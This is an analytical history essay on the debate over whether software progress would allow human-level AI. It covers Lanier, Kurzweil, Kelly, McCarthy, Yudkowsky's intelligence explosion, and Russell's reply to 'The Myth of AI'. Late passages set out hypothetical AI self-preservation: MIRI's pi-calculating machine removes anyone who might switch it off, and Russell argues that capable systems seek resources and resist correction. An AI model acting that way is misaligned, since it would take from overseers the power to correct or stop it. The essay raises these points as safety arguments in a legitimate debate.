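But they already knew how to read DNA and how much of it there was, and they needed only to do it faster. In 2001, nobody had even a slow method of producing human-level intelligence, or a way to tell what fraction of the work was done. Kurzweil also chose this example after it had succeeded. An engineer who was pessimistic about the household nuclear reactors predicted in the 1950s would have been right.

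Kurzweil answered the charge of brittleness by citing the software that lands aircraft and monitors patients in intensive care. He knew of no crash that automated landing software had caused, and said one could not claim the same for human pilots. These examples show that complex software can be reliable. In the sentence Kurzweil was answering, however, Lanier was writing about software that is both reliable and easy to modify, and he had allowed that people could approach this at great expense. Landing software is costly, does a narrow job, and goes through long testing before anyone may change it.

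Lanier had complained that computers responded to a key press more slowly than they had fifteen years earlier. Kurzweil invited him to try a day's work on a fifteen-year-old computer. He thought the delays came mostly from users' demand for new functions and would soon vanish if people stopped asking for them. Wirth had also blamed extra features, but he thought many of them were a waste.

Kurzweil's most detailed evidence was speech recognition:

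| | 1985 | 2001 |
|---|---|---|
| Price | $5,000 | $50 |
| Vocabulary | 1,000 words | 100,000 words |
| Continuous speech | No | Yes |
| Training by the user | 3 hours | 5 minutes |

This is a 10,000-fold improvement in sixteen years, measured crudely in words per dollar. But at Kurzweil's rate of one doubling a year, hardware improved about 65,000-fold in the same period, and a faster computer can search a bigger vocabulary with the same method. More buyers could also have brought the price down. The comparison shows that the product got much better, which Lanier had already conceded for speech recognition, but not how much of the gain came from better programming.

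### A doubling every six years

Kurzweil then gave an estimate for programming itself. He had written software for forty years, and thought that programmers' productivity doubled about every six years. Hardware doubled every year. In Edge's *The Singularity*, a talk from the same period, he explained that engineers put twice as many transistors on a chip every two years and also made them run twice as fast, so that power quadrupled in two years. Over thirty years his two rates give:

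- hardware: 2^30, or about a billionfold
- software productivity: 2^(30/6) = 2^5, or 32-fold

He based the slower rate on his own teams, in which three or four people could do in a few months what a dozen or more had needed a year or more to do 25 years earlier. A dozen people working for a year put in 144 person-months. If "a few months" means three or four, the small team puts in between 9 and 16, which makes it 9 to 16 times as productive and implies a doubling every 6.3 to 7.9 years. A six-year doubling would mean an 18-fold gain, which is possible if the earlier team had more than a dozen people or took more than a year. His comparison of the teams is therefore reasonably consistent with a six-year doubling, though both figures come from his memory of his own projects.

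Kurzweil's estimate supports most of what Lanier said about the fifth belief. By Kurzweil's figures, hardware would improve more than 30 million times as much as programmers' productivity over thirty years. Frederick Brooks had predicted that no single development would make programmers ten times as productive within a decade. At Kurzweil's rate, all developments combined would make them a little over three times as productive in a decade, and ten times as productive only after twenty years. If Kurzweil was right, Lanier exaggerated when he said that software had hardly improved, but was correct that nobody can infer the progress of software from a hardware chart.

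Whether a 32-fold gain would be enough depends on the size of the job. If a program as capable as a person would take a million person-years to write with the tools of 2001, it would take about 31,000 with the tools of 2031, and 3,000 programmers could finish it in roughly a decade. If it would take a billion person-years with the 2001 tools, the same programmers would need about 10,000 years with the 2031 tools. Nobody could estimate the actual figure, because nobody knew how to write the program with any amount of labour. Better tools help programmers build what they already know how to design, so Kurzweil needed a source for the design.

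### The brain as a source of designs

Lanier had described the totalists as waiting for evolution to write their software, like a deus ex machina. Kurzweil rightly complained that this ignored his main thesis. He proposed to study the brain region by region, work out the methods each region uses, and run those methods on computers. He called thirty years a conservative estimate for producing detailed models of all several hundred regions.

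Kurzweil's best evidence was Lloyd Watts's models of more than a dozen brain regions that process sound. A speech recogniser that used these models as its first stage could pick out one speaker against background noise, which earlier systems could not do. Hearing is a relatively easy case, though, because experimenters control exactly what sound goes in. Nobody knows the equivalent input for a region involved in planning or judgement.

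Kurzweil also used the brain to answer Lanier's point that the work a program does often grows faster than its data. The brain thinks in real time with connections at least ten million times slower than electronic circuits, so its methods cannot require an impossible amount of computation. This removes the worry that intelligence might be too big a problem for any hardware, but finding the methods remains difficult.

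Kurzweil's answer to the problem of brittleness was learning. Engineers in his own field, pattern recognition, used neural networks and other systems that organise themselves in response to data. He did not call these systems an easy short cut, but he argued that they can grow more complex without becoming brittle the way explicitly programmed logic does, because nobody has to write each rule by hand. Lanier's examples of brittleness all came from hand-written programs, which left a serious gap in his case.

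Kurzweil also calculated that the genome's 800 million bytes shrink to an estimated 23 million once the repetition is removed, which is less than the size of Microsoft Word. Yet the genome gives rise to a brain with 100 trillion connections, and describing those connections would take about a million times as much information. He concluded that a fairly short set of instructions can produce a mind if random growth and experience fill in the rest. By 2005 he had raised his estimate to between 30 and 100 million bytes, which hardly affects the argument.

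A short program may still be very hard to find. There are 2^184,000,000 possible files of 23 million bytes (184 million bits), and evolution took billions of years to produce one that builds a human brain. Kurzweil hoped to avoid this search by copying the brain, so his forecast for software depended mainly on progress in neuroscience.

### Kurzweil's dates and McCarthy's objection

Kurzweil complained that Lanier had misreported his dates. Lanier's essay put the critical moment in about 2020, and his postscript put the singularity a quarter of the way into the century. Kurzweil himself expected that $1,000 would buy enough computing power to match the brain by 2020, that the software would take until around 2030, and that the singularity would come in perhaps 2040 or 2050. For this purpose, he defined the singularity as the time when nonbiological intelligence dominates biological intelligence.

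In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil moved his forecast for the software slightly earlier. He now expected effective models of human intelligence by the mid-2020s and a computer that could pass the Turing test by the end of that decade. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *The Singularity Is Far*, gave the book's date for the larger transformation as 2045 "or somewhere around then".

The ten-year gap between hardware and software in the 2001 version reflects how fast Kurzweil expected scientists to decode the brain. It does not come from the productivity estimate, which implies only about a threefold improvement in programming over that time.

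Sawyer and McCarthy (2002), in *Ray Kurzweil*, responded on Edge to Kurzweil's talk. John McCarthy objected to putting any date on human-level AI. He agreed that people would build such machines and that the machines would revolutionise society. But he had long held that AI needed new ideas rather than faster computers, and he thought the fundamental conceptual advances required might take five years or 500, though he doubted they would take 500. He was also disappointed that Kurzweil made "cheerleading predictions" without working on the technical problems himself.

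McCarthy's position resembles Lanier's remark about "unforeseen intellectual achievements", but McCarthy expected AI to succeed. His position is also less reassuring than Lanier's, because his uncertainty allows for success in five years as well as in 500.

McCarthy also denied that progress was speeding up. At the start of the nineteenth century, crossing the United States to the Pacific took an expedition, and by 1869 there was a railway. The same century brought the telegraph, anaesthesia, the germ theory of disease and electric light. He suggested that people would find it much less stressful to give up the inventions of the twentieth century for a month than those of the nineteenth. The test favours everyday conveniences over inventions such as antibiotics, which most people could do without for a month, though a few would die. But it is a fair objection to Kurzweil, who had measured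 the speed of computers and the dates of milestones, not how much either had changed people's lives.

### The reply to critics in *The Singularity Is Near*

Kurzweil answered critics in a chapter of his 2005 book, reusing much of his reply to Lanier, including the six-year doubling. The most important addition was evidence of algorithmic progress, which lets the same hardware compute more.

One of his examples was the Fourier transform, which splits a signal such as speech into its component frequencies. Done directly, a transform of *n* points takes about *n*² multiplications. A method that James Cooley and John Tukey published in 1965 takes about (*n*/2) log₂ *n*. For 1,024 points, that is

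1,024² / (512 × 10) ≈ 205

so the new method was about 200 times faster on the same computer. Kurzweil also cited a standard problem in physics, solving a certain type of equation on a three-dimensional grid. Between 1945 and 1985, mathematicians cut the number of operations it required by a factor of 300,000. This works out at about 37% a year, or a doubling roughly every 2.2 years.

These large gains answer Lanier's general complaint that software had stood still while hardware advanced. They also suggest that the six-year figure understates progress, because one clever method can bring as much progress as years of better tools. But in both examples mathematicians knew exactly what the right answer was and looked for a quicker way to reach it. Kurzweil's chess example was closer to the matter in dispute. He reported that in 2002 Deep Fritz, running on eight personal computers, played as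 well as IBM's specialised machine Deep Blue had in 1997, and he credited better pattern recognition.

Kurzweil also acknowledged that improvements in software are less predictable than those in hardware. He quoted the engineers Mark Richards and Gary Shaw, who called them "worm-holes in development time" because a single discovery can save years. Unpredictable discoveries could bring surprises in either direction, and they make a firm date harder to justify. Kurzweil replied that he did not rely on continued gains in software efficiency, because he could count on the hardware. Better hardware would make an intelligent program run faster, but someone still has to discover the program.

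Kurzweil's other new evidence was less helpful to his case. He noted that typical programs had grown from thousands of lines to millions, and that the Joint Strike Fighter's software contained tens of millions. He concluded that engineers could already manage more complexity than a simulated brain would need. Lanier saw this growth as the problem. Thomas Ray, a zoologist who studied digital evolution, pointed to failures in spacecraft and operating systems and doubted that anyone could manage programs ten or a hundred times longer. Kurzweil answered that a machine built to learn would not need billions of lines, so his case again depended on learning systems.

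### Kevin Kelly and the shape of the curve

Kelly had defended the computer metaphor against Lanier in 2000, but in 2006 he attacked the idea of the singularity. The Technium's *The Singularity Is Always Near*, an essay on his website, argued that an exponential curve has no special point. If computing power doubles every year, then

P(t + n) = 2^n × P(t)

An exponential curve after *n* more years is the old curve multiplied by a constant. Redrawing the chart with a taller scale makes last decade's dramatic rise look flat and moves the steep part to the present. Kelly concluded that the singularity is a mirage that moves with the observer. He still thought so when he reposted the essay twenty years later.

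In *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, Kurzweil (2006) accepted the mathematics. He said that by "singularity" he meant something like the event horizon of a black hole, beyond which it is hard to see, and not a point of infinite growth. He argued that a smooth curve can still have sudden effects. When the early Internet grew from 10,000 machines to 80,000, only a few thousand scientists cared, but everyone noticed when it grew from 10 million to 80 million.

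Kurzweil is right about that, but the difference came from the number of people in the world, which is not a feature of the curve. His forecast also needed a threshold from outside the curve, and he based it on the brain. He estimated that simulating all of the brain's regions would require between 10^14 and 10^16 calculations per second, and used the higher figure to be safe. The hardware curve reaches such a threshold at a specific date, so Kelly's argument does not refute the forecast for hardware, but Kurzweil had no such curve and threshold for software.

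Kelly also criticized the chart of milestones called "Countdown to Singularity". It plots the time between major events against how long ago they happened, on logarithmic axes, and the points form a straight line. Kurzweil's version stopped about thirty years before the present. When the blogger Kevin Drum extended the line, it seemed to put the singularity at the present day. Kelly argued that Benjamin Franklin could have drawn the same chart in 1800 and found that the singularity was due then.

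Kelly's point about Franklin does not follow from the chart's geometry alone. Milestones that crowd together around 2000 would not form a straight line on a chart that counts back from 1800. To get one, Franklin would have needed his own list, full of recent events that seemed important in 1800. Kelly's claim is therefore about how people judge importance, and it supports Lanier's suspicion about how the points were chosen.

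Kurzweil called Drum's extension "utterly invalid" because a straight line on a chart with a logarithmic time axis cannot be extended into the future. He wrote that such charts show only that there has been acceleration. He was correct, but this also means that the countdown chart cannot be used to predict when anything will happen.

Kelly also questioned whether people are clever enough to start the process. He distinguished minds that can imagine another kind of mind, minds that can build one as good as themselves, and minds that can build one clever enough to improve on itself in turn. He observed that futurists assume humans belong to the last group, although a chimpanzee is far cleverer than an ant and still cannot make a mind cleverer than its own. Kurzweil replied that humans, unlike chimpanzees, can build instruments, look inside the brain and simulate what they find. He described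 his analysis as something like an existence proof that the software would arrive within a couple of decades. The brain proves that suitable methods exist, but not that anyone will discover them in that time. In the same reply, Kurzweil admitted that until very recently brain research had not been a major source of intelligent algorithms.

### Whether Kurzweil thought the outcome inevitable

Lanier had accused the totalists of believing in historical predestination. Kurzweil answered in 2001 that the story of the twenty-first century "has not yet been written" and that he did not think "any particular story is inevitable". He claimed only that evolution, which for him included technology, would continue at its exponential pace.

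Kurzweil's forecast leaves open whether people would use their new powers well. He expected both great benefits and serious dangers, and called technology a double-edged sword. But the forecast leaves little doubt about machine succession, at least in the milder form he favoured, in which people merge with their machines. He had defined the singularity as the time when nonbiological intelligence dominates, and he expected the exponential pace of technology to bring it about. If that pace is certain, the dominance is too, and people can decide only its consequences. Kurzweil ended by suggesting that he and Lanier agreed that "our destiny is in our hands", then added that he counted technology as part of "our hands". Lanier could not have accepted that, because his argument about responsibility depends on distinguishing people from their machines.

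Forrest Sawyer, who answered Kurzweil alongside McCarthy, objected to the word "destiny" in Kurzweil's 2002 talk. He called it closer to religious dogma than to a fact about evolution, which shows no sign of favouring intelligence over bacteria. He thought people's decisions, or their failure to make any, would shape the near future.

Kurzweil was blunter by 2005. *The Singularity Is Near* says that brain research, better algorithms and faster computers make AI at and beyond the human level "inevitable". He argued that only a worldwide totalitarian system that gave up the idea of progress could stop it, and that even then people would continue the work in secret. Strictly, this falls short of the inevitability claim because it allows for a choice that might prevent machine succession, though Kurzweil thought that choice was terrible and very unlikely.

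His reason was that the technology would come from hundreds of small steps, each harmless in itself, so there was no single project to cancel. Doctors wanted to understand the brain to treat its diseases, and almost every industry wanted faster chips. To prevent the technology, a government would have to stop a great deal of work that people value.

Preventing the Singularity might not require stopping all of this research, however. Kurzweil himself supported what he called fine-grained relinquishment, and praised a guideline under which nanotechnologists would not build anything that could copy itself in the natural environment. If researchers can develop nanotechnology within that limit, they might also be able to study the brain and improve chips without building a machine that surpasses human intelligence. Kurzweil would have replied that this last step is too profitable and too easy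 to hide. He offered much less evidence for that prediction about human behavior than for his predictions about the price of computing.

His book also contains evidence that opposition can slow a technology. He complained that campaigners had delayed Golden Rice, a crop engineered to prevent vitamin A deficiency, by at least five years, and that American regulators held up new medical treatments for five to ten. Yet in a summary that Alan later reprinted in *Responses to contrarianism in AI*, Kurzweil wrote that regulation had so far had "little measurable effect" on the trends he described, and compared controversies to stones in a stream. This was truer of computing than of biology, but he also described the software industry as almost completely unregulated, so its smooth progress does not show what would happen if governments tried to restrain it.

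## How the critique spread and met AI safety, 2006 to 2014

In January 2006, four months after *The Singularity Is Near* came out, Lanier restated his software argument in *The Gory Antigora*, which opened a Cato Unbound debate about the Internet. Over the next eight years he applied his critique to online crowds and to the religious hopes he saw in Silicon Valley. Most of his opponents in 2000 had been optimists, but by 2014 he was also arguing with people who feared that machines would replace humans and whose arguments did not depend on Moore's law.

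### Brittle code and living things

In 2000 Lanier had observed that attempts to evolve software produced little of general use, and in his essay for Cato Unbound he gave a reason. A small change to DNA usually has little or no effect on an organism. People all have different genes, but few have serious birth defects. Natural selection depends on these small effects, because animals that do slightly better leave more offspring. Small changes to software can make it crash, and Lanier thought this left selection too few slight differences to act on.

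Eric Raymond, a programmer and advocate of open source software, called this a "factual howler" in Cato Unbound's *Reply to Lanier*. He gave the example of homeobox genes, which lay out an animal's body. A mutation in one can make a fruit fly grow legs where its antennae should be. Raymond argued that DNA and digital media both rely on error correction and both sometimes fail. People overlook the biological failures, he wrote, because most of the victims die in the womb.

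Lanier answered in Cato Unbound's *Kicking Off the Conversation* that the number of deadly mutations was irrelevant, because adaptation needs only enough survivable mutations, similar enough to one another, for selection to separate signal from noise.

Lanier was right that small genetic changes usually have little effect. Each child is born with several dozen mutations that neither parent had, and most of them do nothing noticeable. Many miscarriages result from large changes, in which a whole chromosome is extra or missing. His claim that small changes usually break software is weaker. Schulte and colleagues later found that more than a third of random changes left a program still passing its tests. Neural networks tolerate small changes even better. Slightly changing the strength of one connection usually changes the output only slightly, and the standard way of training these networks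 depends on this. Lanier had limited his claim to "software as we know it", which left room for an exception like neural networks.

Raymond also disputed lock-in, arguing that a monopolist with no new customers left must keep raising prices until its customers find it cheaper to leave than to stay. Lanier agreed that this could destroy a company, but he feared that Microsoft's code would last longer than the company.

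The essay also updated Lanier's fear about the rich. He imagined a few companies owning the digital meeting places that everyone had to use. By 2025, somebody in Cambodia might live on the equivalent of a dollar a day and pay a robot a quarter to cut out a cancer, while the owners became so rich that they turned into a new species. Lanier called this a farce because brittle software would have a "huge dampening effect" on any such takeoff, but he added that it would become possible, or even normal, if someone got rid of brittleness. This was more candid than his remark in 2000 that bad software was the best insurance humanity had, because he now said what would end that protection.

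Lanier thought that repairing digital systems might take centuries. He told another participant that he was delighted by people who believed in the Messiah or an emergent mind of the Net, so long as they did not expect it soon. He wrote that people who expect such things in their own lifetimes become "nutty, extremist", and he included some believers in the singularity. This is a fair observation about many sects, but a near date does not make a forecast unreasonable, as when an astronomer correctly calculates that an asteroid will hit next year.

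### Crowds and bankers

In May 2006 Lanier published *Digital Maoism* on Edge. He began with Wikipedia, whose article about him kept describing him as a film director because he had once made an experimental short film. He accepted that crowds do well at some narrow tasks, such as setting a price, but objected to treating a crowd's output as wiser than the people who wrote it. The essay extended his critique to the idea of a superior mind made of people. It also extended his argument about responsibility, since nobody in particular has to answer for an anonymous article.

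In October 2008, with banks failing, the writer Richard Dooling applied that argument to finance in The New York Times, suggesting that people had outsmarted themselves with computers. He wrote that Wall Street had loved swaps and derivatives, contracts whose value depends on other assets, because no human regulated them. This "left nobody but the machines in charge," he wrote in a passage that appears in Edge's *The Rise of the Machines*. The financial engineer Emanuel Derman disagreed in *Letter to the NY Times* (2008), replying that computers merely count fast for their human masters and that only fools or idolaters think them wise.

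The Huffington Post's *Man Versus Machine* put Dooling's question to a group of economists and technologists, and printed Lanier's lines on responsibility from 2000 beside their answers. Most of them blamed people. George Dyson said that people had robbed the banks and that the banks needed more computers. Kurzweil blamed borrowing. Some firms held $30 of assets for every dollar of their own money, so a fall of about 3.3% in the assets' value would wipe them out. The computers had reported these ratios, he said, while the humans were "asleep at the switch". He also warned that people might stop paying attention as computers took over routine decisions, which is close to what Lanier feared.

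Cassio Pennachin, an AI developer, pointed out that the rating agencies' models wrongly assumed that one borrower's default did not make another's more likely. Suppose two borrowers each have a 5% chance of defaulting, and an investor loses money only if both do. If the defaults are independent, the chance of a loss is 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%. If the same fall in house prices would cause both borrowers to default, the chance may be as high as 5%, twenty times as high.

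Ben Goertzel, research director of the Singularity Institute, said that risk assessors naturally chose to apply such models, even when the assumptions did not fit, rather than admit that they had no good technique. This fits Lanier's argument well, because the assessor hands a judgement to a program while remaining responsible for the result. But the assessor only needed a number to give his boss, and did not have to believe that the program was intelligent or that history was predestined. The crisis is therefore poor evidence that belief in AI makes people use machines to avoid responsibility, though it is good evidence that they do so.

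### Yudkowsky's distinction

Lanier's case against the fifth belief works best against people who extrapolate from Moore's law. In September 2007 Yudkowsky separated that way of thinking from two others, in an essay for MIRI (2007):

- **Accelerating change**, Kurzweil's view. Technology follows smooth curves, so forecasters can predict when it will reach a threshold such as AI.
- **The event horizon**, Vinge's idea. Nobody can predict what happens after machines become smarter than people, just as nobody can predict the moves of the chess computer Deep Blue without playing as well as Deep Blue.
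- **The intelligence explosion**, proposed by the statistician I. J. Good and defended by Yudkowsky himself. A mind that can improve minds will use its extra intelligence to make further improvements.

Yudkowsky argued that the strong forms of these claims contradict one another. For example, someone who predicts that Moore's law will hold until 2099, even after machines become smarter than any engineer, is assuming that those machines will not speed up engineering.

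He compared the intelligence explosion to a nuclear chain reaction. Let *k* be the average number of further improvements, of similar size, that each improvement makes possible. One improvement leads to *k* more, those lead to *k*² more, and the total is

1 + k + k² + k³ + …

If *k* is less than 1, this adds up to 1/(1 − *k*) improvements, which is 10 when *k* is 0.9 and 100 when *k* is 0.99. If *k* is 1.1, the fiftieth round alone produces roughly 117 improvements, and the process continues until it reaches a physical limit.

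The price of computing does not appear in the formula, and the improvements do not have to follow a smooth curve. Yudkowsky's argument therefore does not depend on Kurzweil's charts, and Lanier's criticism of those charts does not apply to it. The argument also includes no predicted date, because it describes what would happen after someone built a machine that could improve itself.

Lanier's point about brittleness is more relevant. If each improvement leaves a program more tangled, the next one takes more work, and *k* may stay below 1. Fabulich had admitted this possibility in 2000, and Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, later called a similar effect the "complexity brake". Yudkowsky offered no measurement of *k*, so the two sides could still argue about whether it was above 1.

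### The recorded dialogue of 2008

Around the start of November 2008, Bloggingheads.tv, a website that recorded conversations between people at their own computers, posted an 85-minute discussion between Lanier and Yudkowsky. According to the topic list in *A Thoughtful Discussion Regarding The Specter Of Artificial Intelligence* (2008), they discussed whether people are machines, whether anything exists except quarks, and what is wrong with IQ tests. They also discussed Clippy, the animated paperclip in Microsoft Office, which Lanier regarded as a pure expression of AI culture.

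Lanier and Yudkowsky disagreed mainly about consciousness. Yudkowsky expected science to explain it as the working of a physical brain. Lanier denied that it was the kind of thing science could break into parts, and he treated this view as essential to humanism. Yudkowsky protested that he was a humanist too.

They also disagreed about what counts as a good reason for a belief. When Lanier compared AI researchers to religious believers, Yudkowsky wanted to know which of his beliefs was false. Lanier answered with his old complaint that believers in AI wrote bad software. Even if he was right, that would show only that the belief has bad effects, which a true belief can also have.

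Yudkowsky later thought he had been too reluctant to interrupt and had ended up interviewing Lanier. He posted the recording on the blog he then wrote for, whose readers soon became the core of the forum LessWrong. Most commenters sided with Yudkowsky, as one would expect on his own blog. They complained that Lanier laughed at questions instead of answering them and kept appealing to his experience of writing algorithms. Several found it odd that Lanier called other people religious while placing consciousness beyond explanation. Reetz made the same point in *Future Salon speakers Jaron Lanier and Eliezer Yudkowsky square off* (2009), comparing the encounter to a debate between a Baptist minister and a Catholic priest who each believed himself the more objective.

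A few commenters defended Lanier. One took him to mean that science works when a problem has one unknown and many known facts, and that people who reason about AI have so many unknowns that they argue like theologians. This reading is more useful than Lanier's own charge of religion, because it shows what would have to change before the subject became scientific.

Another commenter defended his view of consciousness with an analogy. Mathematicians had good evidence that every odd number above five is the sum of three primes, so someone who can't find the primes for a large number should keep looking. But nobody should look for three primes that add up to North Dakota. If consciousness is what perceives objects and is not an object itself, asking what parts it is made of may be a similar mistake. The commenter was sure that the argument was coherent, but not that it worked.

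Even if it works, it has no bearing on whether a machine could design a better machine. Lanier's strongest objection to the intelligence explosion was that nobody knew how to write the software, and the listeners' comments contain little sign that the two men tested it. One listener regretted this, saying that people should act differently if AI is ten years away than if it is a few thousand years away.

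### AI as a religion

Lanier developed his charge that cybernetic totalism is a religion in *You Are Not a Gadget* (2010). He wrote that some current designs rested on cybernetic totalism, and he hoped they would not become locked in. In a part of the book that appears online at Powell's as *An Apocalypse of Self-Abdication*, he recalled a story that Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI, used to tell over dinner in the early 1980s. In the story, twenty or thirty years into the twenty-first century, robots would build slightly better copies of themselves, and the copies would do the same, faster each time.

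Lanier compared this story with the Rapture, the evangelical belief that Christ will take the faithful up to heaven before the end of the world. Engineers who expect the singularity soon may stop designing machines for people, just as Christians who expect the Rapture soon may neglect the problems of this life. Lanier added that nobody left alive could ever check either belief. Kurzweil's version can be checked, however, because in 2002 he had bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029.

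The book also returned to his argument that people lower themselves to make machines seem smart, which The Fortnightly Review (2010) took to be the book's thesis. Wall Street's trust in computer models that its cleverest employees did not understand now gave Lanier a better example than credit scores.

On 9 August 2010 The New York Times published Lanier's essay *The First Church of Robotics*. Lanier, by then at Microsoft Research, complained that a stream of news about smiling machines and robot teachers encouraged people to think of computers as fellow creatures. He attributed the appeal of this idea to the fear of death. The blog post *Jaron Lanier on the Religion of Singularity* (2010) reproduced a passage in which he wrote that the technical elite "seek some way of thinking that gives us an answer to death". His example was Singularity University, a Silicon Valley institution that Kurzweil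 had helped to found. Lanier said it preached that the Internet would suddenly come together into a superintelligent AI.

In *Jaron Lanier* (2010), the Hannah Arendt Center called Lanier "the most important opponent of the Singularity crowd". But the story he attacked, in which the Internet wakes up, was a weak version of the idea. Kurzweil's and Yudkowsky's versions did not depend on that. Kurzweil expected engineers to copy the brain's methods, and Yudkowsky expected someone to design a program that could improve itself.

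The fear of death is also a poor argument against a forecast. It may explain why Kurzweil wanted to believe in the singularity, and it is a good reason to check his charts with extra care, but cancer researchers can fear death and still be right about cancer. The mixture of religion and engineering was not new either, and much of the engineering worked. *Jaron Lanier Wants to Secularize AI* points out that the historian David Noble had traced the mixture back centuries.

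### "The Myth of AI"

By late 2014 the best-known statements about superhuman AI were warnings. Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk had called it a threat to humanity, and Bostrom had published *Superintelligence*, a book about what might happen if machines surpassed people. Lanier (2014) replied in *The Myth Of AI*, published on Edge, that the people who welcomed a machine takeover and the people who dreaded it believed the same myth. He proposed that fake AI was a greater threat than real AI would be. Dennett had attributed roughly this view to him fourteen years earlier.

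Lanier objected to the mythology around AI, not to the algorithms. He had been chief scientist of a company that Google bought for its face recognition, and he thought it ridiculous to tell anyone not to study deep learning. He argued that the mythology led researchers to promise too much, and that when they failed to deliver, funding collapsed in what the field calls an AI winter. He said it also led people to trust recommendations for films, books and partners from programs that were "vastly overrated".

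A recommendation program learns from what people choose, but people choose partly from what it has already recommended. Lanier concluded that nobody could tell how far such a program measures tastes and how far it manipulates them. This extends his earlier objection to the Turing test. A company could partly answer the objection by withholding recommendations from a random group of users and comparing their choices with those of other users. That would not help much if the group had already spent years following recommendations. Lanier made this point when he said that the system had become too universal to have a baseline.

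His most original example was translation. For about three decades, researchers had looked for a compact algorithm that could translate using dictionaries. In the 1990s, IBM and others got usable results by matching phrases against a large collection of human translations. Because news and slang change daily, translation services need fresh examples, which they take from millions of translators without asking or paying them. Lanier compared this to building a pyramid for a god when the real beneficiaries are the priests. He had argued in 2000 that treating technology as autonomous hides who is to blame, and he now added that it also hides who has earned the money.

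The translators' complaint would be just as strong even if AI were real. A program that translated perfectly would still have learned from their work, and a company that can get that work free has a reason not to pay for it, whatever the company believes about AI.

Lanier answered the warnings directly by imagining cheap drones that anyone could print and send out to kill people. He asked whether it would matter if teenagers, terrorists or an AI were behind them. He said the danger comes from the actuator, the part that acts on the physical world, and that the AI would be "of little importance". He thought society has to stop killer drones from spreading in any case, and that engineers talked about AI to avoid that political problem.

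Lanier was right that limits on dangerous equipment would help against every kind of attacker. But the police can arrest teenagers, who may give up if they lose their drones. A more capable attacker could look for other weapons or persuade people to act for it. MIRI answered in *Three misconceptions in Edge.org's conversation on "The Myth of AI"* (2014) that his claim was like saying humans rule the planet because of their actuators and not their intelligence.

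Eighteen people replied to Lanier on Edge, including Brooks, Dyson, Kelly and Smolin, who had also taken part in the discussion of 2000. Smolin wrote that people who worried about AI seemed to offer only a prediction based on Moore's law. MIRI denied relying on such a prediction. Most parts of AI had no agreed measure of progress, so nobody could plot a curve for them. In a survey of the most cited AI scientists, the median date for an even chance of human-level AI was 2050. MIRI and Bostrom both thought it would probably take longer, but they wanted to start early because they expected the safety problem to take decades to solve. In 2006 Lanier had condemned as extremists only people who expected great events soon, so MIRI and Bostrom were not extremists by his test.

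The psychologist Steven Pinker asked why an intelligent robot would want to depose its masters, since such ambition came from primate evolution. MIRI agreed that intelligence does not itself produce such desires, but argued that almost any goal would give a machine a reason to take control. A machine whose only goal was to calculate digits of pi could calculate more of them by turning everything available into computers and removing anyone who might switch it off.

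Kelly wrote that, as far as he could tell, no AI had yet made a decision its creators regretted. MIRI's counterexample was Knight Capital, an American trading firm whose own automated system had nearly bankrupted it. In August 2012 the firm lost more than $400 million in about 45 minutes because a technician had failed to copy new code to one of eight servers, where an old, unused function began sending out orders. The case supports Lanier as much as MIRI, because the program was brittle, full of old code and not at all intelligent.

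### Stuart Russell's reply

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard AI textbook, gave the most important reply to Lanier's piece. He agreed that many arguments for worrying about AI were unconvincing, especially blunt applications of Moore's law and stories in which machines suddenly become conscious and evil. His own concern was with machines that make high-quality decisions, where quality means success at whatever objective a human designer has specified. He saw two problems:

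1. The objective may not match what people value, which is very hard to pin down.
2. Any sufficiently capable system will prefer to keep itself running and to acquire resources, because both help it with its task.

Russell explained why a small omission in the objective can do great damage. If the outcome depends on *n* variables and the objective mentions only *k* of them, the system will often push the others to extreme values. Suppose that a program divides 100 units of power in a factory between production, *x*, and ventilation, *y*:

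maximise x, subject to x + y ≤ 100

The best solution is *x* = 100 and *y* = 0, which leaves the workers without air. This happens because their air uses power and nobody included it in the objective, not because the program is hostile to them. A variable that does not compete with the objective may be unharmed, but the more options a system has, the more things will compete. Russell compared the result to King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for.

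Much of what Lanier wrote in 2000 does not affect this argument. Russell did not rely on any of the first five beliefs, and a machine can pursue a bad objective whether or not anyone mistakes it for a person.

Lanier's doubts about software still matter, because the danger does not arise until someone can build a machine that makes very good decisions. But Lanier had said only that this would take unforeseen intellectual achievements, and Russell began his reply with an example of one. On 11 September 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed getting power from atoms as "moonshine", and the next day Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Russell chose this example in hindsight, and other breakthroughs have taken centuries. But he needed to show only that the possibility was large enough to justify preparing, not when it would happen, and ignorance about when a discovery will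 come is a reason to prepare.

The difficulty of writing good software also has a different effect in Russell's version. Lanier had counted on bad software to keep machines weak. Russell feared a machine with excellent methods and a badly written objective, and a mistake in the objective would not protect people from such a machine. Frederick Brooks had said that the hard part of programming is deciding what the program should do, and stating everything that people value may be the hardest case.

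The argument about responsibility applies equally to Russell's machines. People choose the objective and decide whether to connect the machine to the Internet and its billions of screens. Russell also thought researchers could choose differently, and asked them to make alignment with human values part of the definition of AI, just as containment is part of research on nuclear fusion. He did not think anyone could or should regulate basic research, so he left the choice largely to the people Lanier wanted to hold responsible. But if a machine works to keep itself running, its makers may be unable to correct their mistake, even if they are clearly to blame for it.

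Russell added that even relatively unintelligent systems would need objectives that match human values. The recommendation programs Lanier discussed are a good example. If a program's objective is to maximise clicks, that objective leaves out its users' tastes and judgement, and the program may get more clicks by changing them. Lanier thought this happened because people trusted a mediocre program too much. On Russell's account, it could happen even if people did not trust the program at all, as long as it was good at getting them to click.

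## The software argument against the record, 2001 to 2026

Russell's warning and the optimists' hopes both mattered only if somebody could write the software that Lanier expected to remain unwritten. By December 2026, his reasons for doubt could be checked against twenty-five years of evidence.

### The complexity brake

The best-known restatement of Lanier's case is *The Singularity Isn't Near*, an article Paul Allen and the computer scientist Mark Greaves wrote for *Technology Review* in October 2011. They argued, according to AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near*, that human-level AI requires software as well as hardware, and that to get the software, people must understand the brain in detail, find a way to duplicate brains, or create something equivalent from scratch. Allen and Greaves expected none of these by 2045, Kurzweil's date for the singularity.

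They thought a "complexity brake" would slow the study of the brain. As scientists learn more about a natural system, they need more specialised knowledge to get further, so each advance takes more work than the last. Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns describes the opposite effect. Both can operate at once, and the pace of progress depends on which is stronger.

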